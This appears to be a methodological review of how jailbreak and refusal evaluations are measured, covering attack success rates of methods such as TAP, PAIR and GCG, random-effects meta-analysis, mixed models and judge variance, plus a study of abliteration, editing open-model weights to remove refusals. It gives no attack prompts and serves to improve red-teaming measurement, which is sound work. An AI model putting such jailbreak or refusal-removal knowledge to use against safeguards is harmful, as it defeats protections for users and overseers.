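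Later work has made the most progress on inconsistent code. Several toolboxes run many attacks through the same software, though Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers still write their own code because the toolboxes are inflexible or unreliable. Fang and colleagues used their toolbox to test all 30 attacks on 10 models with one judge. The average attack success rate was 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reproducing an attack on one model was a poor predictor of its success on another. For example, an attack called TAP reached 86% on GPT-4o in the reproduction test but 0% on GPT-5.1 in the 10-model test.

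Mu compared six judges on the same labelled responses, and Feng and colleagues showed how to estimate the effect of extra tries. However, *Jailbreak Foundry* still runs each attack with its original number of tries to reproduce it faithfully.

The complaint about small test sets has had the least effect. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests in 2026, as did Lee and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues used 100, though the 50 used by Nguyen and colleagues are a subset of AdvBench that PAIR's creators had already chosen to remove near-duplicates. The common test in *Jailbreak Foundry* also draws on AdvBench, which Souly and colleagues had criticised for repetition because 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions.

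Beyer and colleagues concede that small sets are useful, since running an attack on one request can take hundreds of thousands of calculations by the model. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack with a large effect works, but too few to rank two attacks whose success rates are 10 percentage points apart.

### Do published rates lean high?

Researchers who try several settings and publish the best result will report a higher ASR than a typical setting gives. Beyer and colleagues write that most papers report a single setting, usually the one with the highest ASR that the available computing power allows, but they give no count. Based on the attacks they tried, Souly and colleagues think it is "perhaps more common than not" for an attack's creators to exaggerate its effectiveness substantially. Much of the exaggeration they describe comes from lenient judges, not from the choice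 of settings.

The bijection results from Maple and colleagues are direct evidence that success depends on the attack's settings, since the best setting succeeded several times as often as the average one. But across both attacks and all the models they tested, trying every setting raised the success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points over the best setting alone, so a published best rate can understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

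Published rates could also be too high if researchers tend to report their luckiest runs, and reruns would then come out lower. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90% scored 3.2 points lower on average when rerun, while the other 15 scored 3.7 points higher. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because unusually high results tend to be followed by lower ones and a rate near 100% has little room to rise. The average change across all 30 attacks was near zero, which gives no sign of a large bias from lucky runs. A small bias could still be hidden, because Fang and colleagues repaired only the attacks that fell short.

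Their test also cannot detect bias from the choice of settings, because they copied the settings each paper had featured. Rerunning published attacks cannot show how many failed attacks went unpublished.

Selection can also make an attack look worse when a rival team runs it as a baseline. Beyer and colleagues note that papers usually run GCG with its default settings, which take many steps and make it look compute-intensive, although it can reach substantial ASRs with far fewer steps. When Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, they gave GCG far fewer tries. Published rates may therefore be biased upward in the paper that introduces an attack and downward in papers that use it as a baseline.

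## Estimating heterogeneity with random-effects meta-analysis

Trials of the same drug often give different results. Medical researchers use meta-analysis to combine such trials and estimate how much of the disagreement is real rather than due to chance. The same statistical methods apply to jailbreak and refusal tests if each template, model snapshot or paper is treated as a trial. They estimate how much the true rates vary and give a range for the rate of an untested template.

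The Variant Sensitivity Measure that Maple and colleagues proposed also describes the spread across templates, but part of that spread is due to chance. Random-effects meta-analysis first estimates how much spread chance alone would produce.

### An average that hides the differences

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to a model in each of five templates, and the attack succeeds on 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 of them. The simplest summary pools the results into 250 successes in 1,000 attempts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 28%. None of the five observed rates (10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%) lies inside that interval.

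The interval is narrow because the formula treats the 1,000 attempts as tests of one underlying rate. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tests AI workflows for healthcare, pools results this way, combining five models to report each ASR on 100 trials. Pooling is understandable because each model faced only 20 attacks of each type, and 4 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 42%. The researchers warn that the 100 trials are not fully independent, because every model faced the same 20 scenarios.

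Random-effects meta-analysis drops the assumption of one underlying rate. It describes the result for template *i* as

observed result = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is the average over all templates, *u*ᵢ is template *i*'s true value minus that average, and *e*ᵢ is the sampling error from testing only 200 requests. The model assumes that *u*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are normally distributed. The variance of *u*ᵢ is the between-group variance, τ² (tau squared).

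A fixed-effect model instead sets τ² to zero. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial for medical researchers, compares this model to several people measuring the height of one wall, where any disagreement is measurement error. A random-effects model is more like measuring depression in different clinics, where the patients and the treatment differ.

### Log-odds, variances and weights

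Analysts usually work with log-odds, because a bell curve has no limits and a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. If template *i* has *s*ᵢ successes on *n*ᵢ requests, its log-odds and their sampling variance are

*y*ᵢ = ln( *s*ᵢ / (*n*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) )

*v*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ + 1/(*n*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

For the first template, *y* is ln(20/180) = −2.197 and *v* is 1/20 + 1/180 = 0.0556. The formula e^*y* / (1 + e^*y*) converts a log-odds value back into a rate. The variance formula assumes 200 separate requests. If the evaluator had run 40 requests five times each, *v* would be too small, because repeated runs of one request tend to agree.

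Each template then gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance, *w*ᵢ = 1/*v*ᵢ, so that more precise results count for more.

| Template | Successes in 200 | Rate | Log-odds *y* | Variance *v* | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | −2.197 | 0.0556 | 18.0 |
| B | 30 | 15% | −1.735 | 0.0392 | 25.5 |
| C | 40 | 20% | −1.386 | 0.0313 | 32.0 |
| D | 60 | 30% | −0.847 | 0.0238 | 42.0 |
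| E | 100 | 50% | 0.000 | 0.0200 | 50.0 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is

*ȳ* = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ = −163.7 / 167.5 = −0.977,

which corresponds to a rate of 27%. This is the fixed-effect estimate. It is higher than 25% because log-odds are most precise near a rate of 50%, so template E counts almost three times as much as template A. Its confidence interval, 24% to 30%, is as misleadingly narrow as the first one.

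### How much of the spread is real

Cochran's Q measures how far the templates lie from their weighted average, relative to their sampling error:

Q = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)².

The five templates contribute 26.8, 14.6, 5.3, 0.7 and 47.8 to Q, for a total of 95.2. If all *k* templates had the same true rate, Q would average about *k* − 1, which is 4 here, and would exceed 13.3 only 1% of the time. Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain a Q of 95.2.

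Q grows with the number of templates and requests, so it does not measure the spread directly. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published the most common way to convert it into a variance in 1986. Cairns and Prendergast (2020), in *On ratio measures of population heterogeneity for meta-analyses*, give it as

τ² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ² / Σ*w*ᵢ),

with any negative result set to zero. The numerator is the part of Q that chance does not explain, and the denominator converts it to squared log-odds. In the example,

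τ² = (95.2 − 4) / (167.5 − 6,262.25/167.5) = 91.2 / 130.1 = 0.70.

The square root, τ, is 0.84, which is the standard deviation of the templates' true log-odds. Together with the average calculated below, this implies that about two-thirds of templates have true rates between 11% and 41%.

I squared expresses the same excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q = 91.2 / 95.2 = 96%.

About 96% of the observed variation between templates is therefore heterogeneity, and about 4% is sampling error.

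### The average template and the next one

The random-effects average uses new weights that include the between-template variance:

*w*ᵢ* = 1 / (*v*ᵢ + τ²)

μ̂ = Σ*w*ᵢ**y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ*.

The new weights range only from 1.32 for template A to 1.39 for template E. Since τ² is 0.70 and the sampling variances are below 0.06, knowing one template's rate precisely adds little information about templates in general. The weighted average is −8.308 / 6.804 = −1.221, or a rate of 22.8%. This is the estimated rate of the median template in the population, so it differs slightly from the simple average of 25%.

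The usual standard error of this average is √(1/Σ*w*ᵢ*) = 0.383. Even with unlimited requests in each template, it would fall only to about 0.374. Multiplying 0.383 by 1.96 gives an interval of 12% to 38%, but this calculation treats τ² as known exactly. The Hartung–Knapp method instead uses the spread that the evaluator actually observed. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, gives it as

*q* = Σ*w*ᵢ*(*y*ᵢ − μ̂)² / (*k* − 1)

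interval = μ̂ ± *t* × √(*q* / Σ*w*ᵢ*).

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 for five templates and 12.7 for two. In the example *q* is 0.98, so the interval is −1.221 ± 2.78 × 0.379, or 9% to 46%. A common modification sets *q* to 1 whenever it is below 1, to avoid intervals that are too narrow by chance. This barely changes the interval in the example. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) uses the modified version to pool results from three tasks.

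Brini and Leung recommend the Hartung–Knapp interval over the older normal interval, especially with fewer than ten studies, because the older one is often too narrow. An analyst can still estimate τ² with the DerSimonian–Laird formula, as the example does, and use Hartung–Knapp for the interval.

All of these intervals describe the average. Someone who wants to know how a sixth template will perform needs a prediction interval, which adds the variance between templates:

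μ̂ ± *t* × √(τ² + 1/Σ*w*ᵢ*).

Here the square root is √(0.701 + 0.147) = 0.921. With the same *t* of 2.78, the interval runs from −3.778 to 1.336 on the log-odds scale, or from 2% to 79%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts added together | 25% | 22% to 28% |
| Fixed-effect average | 27% | 24% to 30% |
| Random-effects average, normal interval | 23% | 12% to 38% |
| Random-effects average, Hartung–Knapp interval | 23% | 9% to 46% |
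| True rate under a new template | – | 2% to 79% |

In medicine, too, confidence intervals and prediction intervals often lead to different conclusions. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, cite a 2016 study of meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. In about 70% of the meta-analyses whose confidence interval excluded zero effect, the prediction interval still allowed for no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction, in a future study.

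### How uncertain the between-template variance is

Five templates are too few to estimate τ² precisely. The Q-profile method recalculates Q using the weights implied by each candidate value of τ². The confidence interval contains the values for which Q stays within the range expected by chance. In the example, the estimate of τ² is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 5.9. At the lower limit, the middle 95% of templates would have true rates between about 11% and 43%. At the upper limit, their rates would range from less than 1% to 97%.

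The prediction interval above treats 0.70 as certain and relies on *t* to compensate. Statisticians disagree about how to choose *t*. Verí uses *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, while a widely used method from 2008 uses *k* − 2, which would widen the example's interval to between 1.5% and 85%. Kronthaler and Held consider the choice rather arbitrary. Their method averages over the plausible values of τ² instead of picking one, and in their simulations its intervals usually achieved the intended 95% coverage when there were more than three studies. Brini and Leung recommend prediction intervals mainly for meta-analyses of ten or more studies, and resampling methods for smaller ones.

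Small meta-analyses are common despite these problems. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, collected 40 from German health assessments, 21 of which combined only two studies. In most of their simulations with few studies and real heterogeneity, normal intervals contained the true average less than 95% of the time. Adjusted intervals did better but were sometimes too wide to support any conclusion. As a compromise, they suggest a Bayesian analysis, which adds prior information about plausible values of τ².

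An evaluator with three templates has the same problem. The interval will be either unreliable or very wide, so it may be more honest to report the three rates separately.

### What I squared leaves out

A high I² means that most of the observed variation is real, but that variation may be tiny. For example, five templates with observed rates of 24%, 24.5%, 25%, 25.5% and 26%, each tested on 100,000 requests, would have an I² of 97%. This is slightly higher than in the example where rates ran from 10% to 50%, because the sampling error is very small even compared with these trivial differences.

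Yang, Lin and Tong (2021), in *IQ*, make the same point with three fixed populations. With 4 people sampled from each, the share of variation due to real differences is 19%. With 40 it is 71%, and with 400 it is 96%. Under the standard Cochrane guidance, the first would count as possibly unimportant and the last as considerable. If τ² stays at 0.70 in the five-template example, testing 20 requests per template lowers the expected I² to about 70%, and testing 2,000 raises it to 99.6%.

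*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of how language models imitate human users, treats eight models as eight studies and pools one effect under three prompt formats. The format with the highest I² (85%) had a τ of 0.028, while another with an I² of only 63% had a slightly larger τ of 0.033. Ranking these two formats by I² would reverse their order by τ. Both prediction intervals included zero, so the paper warns against treating the pooled value as a universal constant.

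Cairns and Prendergast prefer to report τ relative to the size of the average effect. That works poorly for an ASR on the log-odds scale, where an average of zero just means a rate of 50%. The ratio would grow without limit as the average approached 50%, however similar the templates were. Converting τ into a range of rates, such as the 11% to 41% above, avoids this problem.

### Templates with no successes

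The log-odds formulas are undefined when an attack never succeeds, because they require taking the logarithm of zero and dividing by zero. For example, Maple and colleagues' code-based attack never succeeded on Llama in 24 of its 36 settings, each tested on 100 requests.

A traditional correction for zero counts adds 0.5 to both the successes and the failures. Zero successes in 100 then become 0.5 successes and 100.5 failures, a rate of about 0.5%. Adding 0.1 instead would give about 0.1%, and the data provide no reason to prefer either number. Two-thirds of the settings would have a rate set by this choice, so the estimate of τ² would depend heavily on it.

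A binomial mixed model avoids the repair by working with the counts themselves:

*s*ᵢ follows a binomial distribution with *n*ᵢ tries and success probability *p*ᵢ

ln( *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) ) = μ + *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ has variance τ².

This model can use a count of zero successes in 100 without special treatment. That count has a probability of 37% if the true rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%, so it favours low rates without identifying a single one. A computer searches for the μ and τ² that make all the counts together most likely. Feng and colleagues' model of best-of-*K* success works similarly, with requests as the groups and a Beta distribution in place of the bell curve.

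*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits a binomial mixed model to 20,812 attacks and responses. The model includes a random shift like *u*ᵢ for each risk domain, source template and target model. The researchers use it to test whether properties of the instructions, such as length and whether they contain examples, affect the chance of an attack succeeding.

These models do not make up for having too few groups, and Seide and colleagues found that some versions often failed to produce a usable answer. The true rates may also not follow a bell curve. If an attack works under 12 settings and is impossible for the language model to follow under 24, the true rates form two clusters, and a single μ and τ² describe neither.

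### When a new template resembles the old ones

Prediction intervals rely on the assumption that the templates, including the new one, are exchangeable. This means that before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect a higher rate from one template than from another, as if all of them were drawn at random from the same large pool.

Evaluators rarely choose templates at random, and published ones are usually those that worked. A random template would probably succeed less often than these, and one an attacker has tuned against the model would probably succeed more often. The range of 2% to 79% is therefore a reasonable forecast only for another template chosen the same way as the first five.

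Lee and colleagues tested the PAIR attack against GPT-5.5 inside five research scaffolds, where it succeeded on 30, 30, 28, 27 and 19 of 50 requests. The formulas give a Q of 6.5, a τ² of 0.05 and an I² of 38%. The average success rate is 54%, and the prediction interval for a sixth scaffold runs from 35% to 72%. Without any scaffold, PAIR succeeded on 2% of the requests. This doesn't invalidate the interval, which applies only to similar research scaffolds, but it would be a serious mistake to read the interval as the range for PAIR against GPT-5.5 in general.

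All five scaffolds used the same 50 requests, so the five estimates share part of their sampling error. The formulas assume independent errors, so they probably understate τ² here. Models for crossed designs, in which every request is paired with every scaffold, include a separate variance term for requests.

Sometimes only the tested groups matter. A company that uses only three system prompts needs the rate for each one and doesn't need a forecast for other prompts. Similarly, *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* describes its pooling as a summary of only the three tasks in the study.

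### A time trend across model versions

Model versions are clearly not exchangeable, because they come in order and developers try to improve them. Meta-regression handles this by adding a known property of each group to the model:

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ could be the release date, the type of scaffold or the judge, and β₁ is the change in log-odds when *x* rises by one. The between-group variance now covers only the differences that *x* does not explain.

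Suppose the five results in the example came from one template and five successive snapshots, released three months apart, and the ASR fell from 50% to 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Let *x* be 0 for the first snapshot and 4 for the last. The fitted line for the log-odds starts at −0.14 and falls by 0.55 with each release, so the odds of a successful attack drop by about 42% each time. The Hartung–Knapp interval for that drop, now with three degrees of freedom, runs from about 30% to 52%. The residual Q is 3.1, close to the 3 expected from chance alone, and τ² falls from 0.70 to 0.0015.

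The line also predicts an ASR of 5% for the next snapshot, with a prediction interval of 3% to 10%. An analysis that ignored the order of the snapshots would give an interval of 2% to 79%. If the same five rates had come in a jumbled order, the slope could have been near zero and τ² would have stayed large.

A forecast like this assumes that the trend continues. In Franco's comparison of Anthropic models, a line through the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would have put the next model's ASR at about 1.3%, but Fable 5.1 scored 8.19%. Adding the attacker model to the regression would not help, because it changed at the same time as the version being tested, so their effects cannot be separated.

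Meta-regression also needs many groups. Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies for each explanatory variable, and five snapshots is well below that. They add that the results show associations, not causes, even if every study was a randomised trial.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) ran into both problems in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared messages from language models with messages from people. On average the two were equally persuasive, but I² was 76%. Model type, conversation format and topic did not significantly explain the variation between estimates individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the between-study variance and left a residual I² of 36%.

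That 82% is weak evidence, because a regression with several variables and 12 data points will fit well partly by luck. The variables also overlap. Every study of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every study of Claude used interactive conversations, so we can't tell from the data whether the newer models or the conversations made the difference. Jailbreak papers have a similar problem when they test newer models with newer judges and attacks.

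### Uses in research on language models

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, treated each test task as a study. They gave GPT-5.2 science problems with and without ten solved examples, using 12 tasks in each of five subjects and 50 trials per task in each condition. The examples lowered accuracy in chemistry by 6.2 points, which was significant in an ordinary test on the 600 pairs of trials (p = 0.007).

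The random-effects analysis did not find a statistically significant effect (p = 0.24). The effects on individual chemistry tasks ranged from −56 to +66 points, and I² was 95%. The examples clearly changed the results on some tasks, but effects that vary this much across 12 tasks are not good evidence of a general effect on chemistry. The same problem arises when a jailbreak template is tested on hundreds of requests from a handful of topics.

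Jang and colleagues found that the effects in economics (−12.8 points, I² of 91%) and geoscience (+13.1 points, I² of 95%) remained significant. They used normal intervals, and the one for geoscience ran from +1.0 to +25.2 points. A plain t interval over the 12 published task differences, which is close to what Hartung–Knapp would give, runs from about −4 to +31 points. This interval includes zero, so the geoscience result is less secure than the normal interval suggests. The economics result remains significant, with a t interval of about −28 to −3 points.

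The weighting can matter more than the interval. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) pooled one set of results with the DerSimonian–Laird method and got +0.71 and +0.38, while the unweighted averages were −0.06 and −0.74. A few of the estimates were ratios with denominators close to zero, which made them extreme and very imprecise. Weighting by precision reduced their influence.

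### Pooled results on jailbreaks and refusals

No one appears to have published a random-effects meta-analysis that combines attack success rates or refusal rates from different papers. Researchers have instead summarised the spread within their own experiments, usually without estimating τ². Weidener and colleagues found a 94.5-point gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among 19 models. They examined possible explanations one at a time and found, for example, no significant difference in over-refusal between American and Asian models (p = 0.39). *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* estimates an average effect across models, using a regression that allows for repeated use of the same prompts, but does not estimate how much the models differ.

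*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) comes closest to a random-effects analysis of refusal. It examines whether editing the weights of open models to remove refusal has become harder in newer releases. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of four model families and measured the share of 972 harmful prompts that each edited model still refused. After one class of edits, the newer release refused more often by 10.8 percentage points in Qwen, 4.8 in Gemma and 36.9 in OLMo, and less often by 1.2 points in Mistral Small.

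The pooled difference was +12.8 points, with a Hartung–Knapp interval of −13.9 to +39.5, so four pairs are not enough to determine even the direction of the average change. The formula above gives a prediction interval of roughly −47 to +73 points for a fifth family.

Young's I² depended on which sources of error were included. With only the sampling error from the 972 prompts, it was 99% to 100% across the analyses. But the editing process is also partly random, and repeating it on two smaller models gave refusal rates with a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs. When Young added this variation to the error of each estimate, I² fell to between 20% and 89%, depending on the analysis.

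For the one class of edits, I² fell because rerun noise accounts for part of the variance. By rough arithmetic, the four differences have a variance of about 282 squared points, of which about 56 is rerun noise, leaving an I² of about 80%. Using the log-odds scale, or assuming that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, lowers I² further. The pooled interval hardly changed in any of these cases, because the Hartung–Knapp method bases it on the observed spread of the differences, whatever the source.

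Young added the pooled analysis after seeing the results and assumed that large models vary between runs as much as the small ones did. The differences between releases that it combines all come from a single set of experiments, so it is not a synthesis of the literature.

Combining results from published papers would be harder. If two papers studied the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but one scored responses by keyword matching and the other used a model judge, a meta-analysis would produce a very large τ² that looked like real differences between studies.

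Brini and Leung think researchers give up on pooling too easily when studies differ, and argue that the decision should depend on whether the combined question makes sense. By that standard, one analysis could include papers that used different models or templates, with those differences as explanatory variables. Papers whose judges measure different things are a worse fit. Verí reviewed questionnaires about AI skills and found that their reliability had been reported in several incompatible ways, so he decided against pooling because a pooled figure "would answer no coherent measurement question".

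The most suitable data already exist in experiments that use a single judge. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on 10 models with one judge. This would give 30 groups for each model, enough for a usable estimate of τ² and for two or three explanatory variables. The estimate would describe the spread among published attacks that someone had been able to rebuild.

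## Separating the sources of variation in repeated evaluations

A random-effects meta-analysis sorts results into groups of one kind, such as templates, and estimates one variance between them. Many jailbreak tests have several kinds of group. For example, an evaluator might send 50 requests in five templates to four models and have three judges score every response, which gives 3,000 verdicts. A single between-template variance (tau squared) would not distinguish templates that work better on every model from templates that only seem to work better because one judge scores their responses wrongly. More templates would help with the first source of variation and more judges with the second. The 3,000 verdicts are also far from independent, since each request appears in 60 of them.

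### A model with a term for each source

Statisticians analyse such data with a crossed mixed model. "Crossed" means that every request meets every template, model and judge. Let *p* be the probability that judge *j* marks model *m*'s response to request *i* in template *t* as a success. Then

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = μ + Rᵢ + Tₜ + Mₘ + Jⱼ + RTᵢₜ + RMᵢₘ + RJᵢⱼ + TMₜₘ + TJₜⱼ + MJₘⱼ + Cᵢₜₘⱼ

and each run gives a success with probability *p* and a failure otherwise.

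Here μ is the overall level. R, T, M and J are the main effects of the request, template, model and judge, so Jⱼ is high for a judge who is lenient about everything. The terms with two letters are interactions. C is the effect specific to one cell, meaning one combination of request, template, model and judge. Rerun noise has no separate term because it is the random draw at the end.

Some of these interactions are large in practice. In one template-by-judge interaction, keyword matching gave Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack a far higher success rate than a model judge did, although the two methods roughly agreed on persuasive rewording. In a model-by-judge interaction, changing the judge reversed the ranking of Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

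The statistical model is called "mixed" because some of its terms are random and others are fixed. A company choosing between four language models would treat the language models as fixed, since it only wants to compare those four. It would treat the test requests as random, since its users will send different ones. The variance of each random term is called a variance component.

### What a single run per cell hides

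An evaluator who runs each cell only once cannot separate the C term from rerun noise. If half of the cells succeed, every cell might have a 50% chance of success, or half of the cells might always succeed and the others always fail. A second run of every cell distinguishes these possibilities, because the two verdicts would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

Large public datasets often have this limitation. A Stanford laboratory publishes a table of *XSTest* results for 81 models on all 450 questions, with one response per cell and 36,450 in total. The laboratory fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each result from the evaluated model's ability minus the question's difficulty, with no interactions. On cells left out of the fitting, it ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 90% of the time. Model ability and question difficulty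 therefore explain much of the pattern. The remaining variation could be rerun noise, or some models could reliably fail particular questions, and one response per cell is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

If a study uses only one judge, the judge's general leniency becomes part of μ, its leniency towards one model becomes part of that model's effect, and its leniency about one request becomes part of that request's effect. No analysis of the data can then separate the judge's leniency from these quantities.

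Repeated runs can measure rerun noise only if each run produces a new answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran every cell three times and at first found no rerun noise, because the service relaying the calls had returned an identical cached answer in 99.8% of the repeated cells.

### Planning a test with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, uses the variance components to plan better tests. The G-study is a small crossed test used to estimate the components. The D-study ("D" for decision) then predicts, without new data, the error of any planned design by dividing each component by the number of requests, templates, judges or runs that design averages over.

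When the aim is to compare models, only the terms that involve the model matter. A template that raises every model's attack success rate (ASR) equally drops out of the comparison. Working directly with success rates instead of log-odds, and leaving out the more complicated interactions, the error variance of one model's rate is

error variance = σ²(RM) / *n*(requests) + σ²(TM) / *n*(templates) + σ²(MJ) / *n*(judges) + σ²(rest) / *n*(all verdicts).

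The difference between two models has twice this variance. Suppose a pilot study finds standard deviations of 25 percentage points for the request-by-model term, 6 for template-by-model, 5 for model-by-judge and 30 for the rest. The table shows what four designs would achieve.

| Design | Verdicts per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 template, 1 judge, 1 run | 100 | 12.3 points |
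| The same with 10 runs | 1,000 | 11.7 points |
| The same with 1,000 requests | 1,000 | 11.2 points |
| 100 requests, 5 templates, 2 judges, 1 run | 1,000 | 7.3 points |

The template and judge terms are the smallest of the four, but the first three designs use only one template and one judge, so the formula divides those terms by one. Using ten times as many requests or runs therefore barely reduces the error, whereas spreading the same number of verdicts over more templates and judges cuts it by about 40%.

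The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient, or reliability:

G = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + error variance).

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variation in the models' scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If G is close to 1, a repeat with new requests, templates and judges would rank the models in much the same order. Researchers conventionally ask for a G of at least 0.8.

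### Why judges usually matter most

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. It used 141 responses from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three judge models scored each response many times, with different instruction wordings and temperatures. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average safety score.

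| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of the instructions × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions | under 0.5% |
| Rerun noise | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. This figure is rough because there were only three judges, though it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them. About 94% of the responses were plainly safe, and the disagreement came from the other 6%.

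The shares describe an average over this design, so a different design would change them. Rerun noise was one of the larger components for a single verdict, but it almost disappears from the average because the calculation divides it by the total number of verdicts and divides the judge component only by three. "Wording" here appears to mean the wording of the judges' instructions, because the responses were fixed. Its tiny share therefore does not conflict with the large effects of jailbreak templates.

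In the other datasets that Messing analysed, too, one or two sources accounted for most of the variance, and the judge was most often one of them. Temperature and extra runs mattered much less. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was an exception because it has an answer key instead of a judge. There, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for under 3%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer and left many responses cut off. Including it would have raised the share for wording to 70%, so these shares depend heavily on which variants are tested.

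Messing's D-study compared 360 possible designs for the safety test. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Within the original budget, using fewer responses and more judges would lower the error by 9%.

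### Why more requests cannot fix a single judge

Messing's statistical model has no term for the interaction between the judge and the model being tested. Anand estimated that interaction from about 350,000 verdicts. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5 on four sets of general questions.

In the formula for the error variance, the model-by-judge component has only the number of judges beneath it. With one judge it stays at full size even if the number of questions is unlimited, while every other term shrinks to nothing. The reliability of a test with one judge therefore has a ceiling:

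highest possible G = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(MJ)).

The table shows the ceilings Anand measured and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
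| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Anand bases the main conclusions on the other six, which are current models. A single judge drawn from those six reaches 0.8 on two of the question sets and falls just short on MT-Bench. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on which judges an evaluator might plausibly have used.

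How judges score matters at least as much. Anand's scoring instructions were generic. Giving the judges MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers for the same questions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. Asking them only which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so an evaluator has to run both orders.

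None of Anand's question sets tests jailbreaks or refusals, and their answers were scored from 0 to 5 or compared in pairs rather than given a yes-or-no verdict on harm. The ceiling for jailbreak tests is therefore unknown. However, the gap between the two judges that Beyer and colleagues compared varied from model to model, so the interaction between judge and model does exist in jailbreak tests. Sending more requests would not have removed that variation.

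Using several copies of one judge also does little to correct for that judge's biases. When Anand ran the same model through two providers, the variance between the two sets of verdicts was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the variance between verdicts from different current models. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard requires three verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini to agree, which guards against rerun noise but not against that model's leniencies.

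High reliability does not make the judges right either. Anand also checked the judges against human ratings of text summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement between the judges' ranking and that of three human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Small shares and large effects

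Gringras made a similar breakdown of the scaffold experiment, which crossed six models with four configurations and four benchmarks.

| Source | Share of variation in outcomes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Within cells | 77.6% |

The 0.5% share includes the 7.3-point drop in safe responses under the map-reduce scaffold. The share is small because each response is either safe or unsafe, so single outcomes vary much more than the configurations' average rates. At an average safe rate of 74%, the variance of single outcomes is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four configurations had average rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of those rates is about 0.0009, less than half a percent of 0.19. Shares of the variance in yes-or-no outcomes are nearly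 always small, so they are a poor guide to whether an effect matters.

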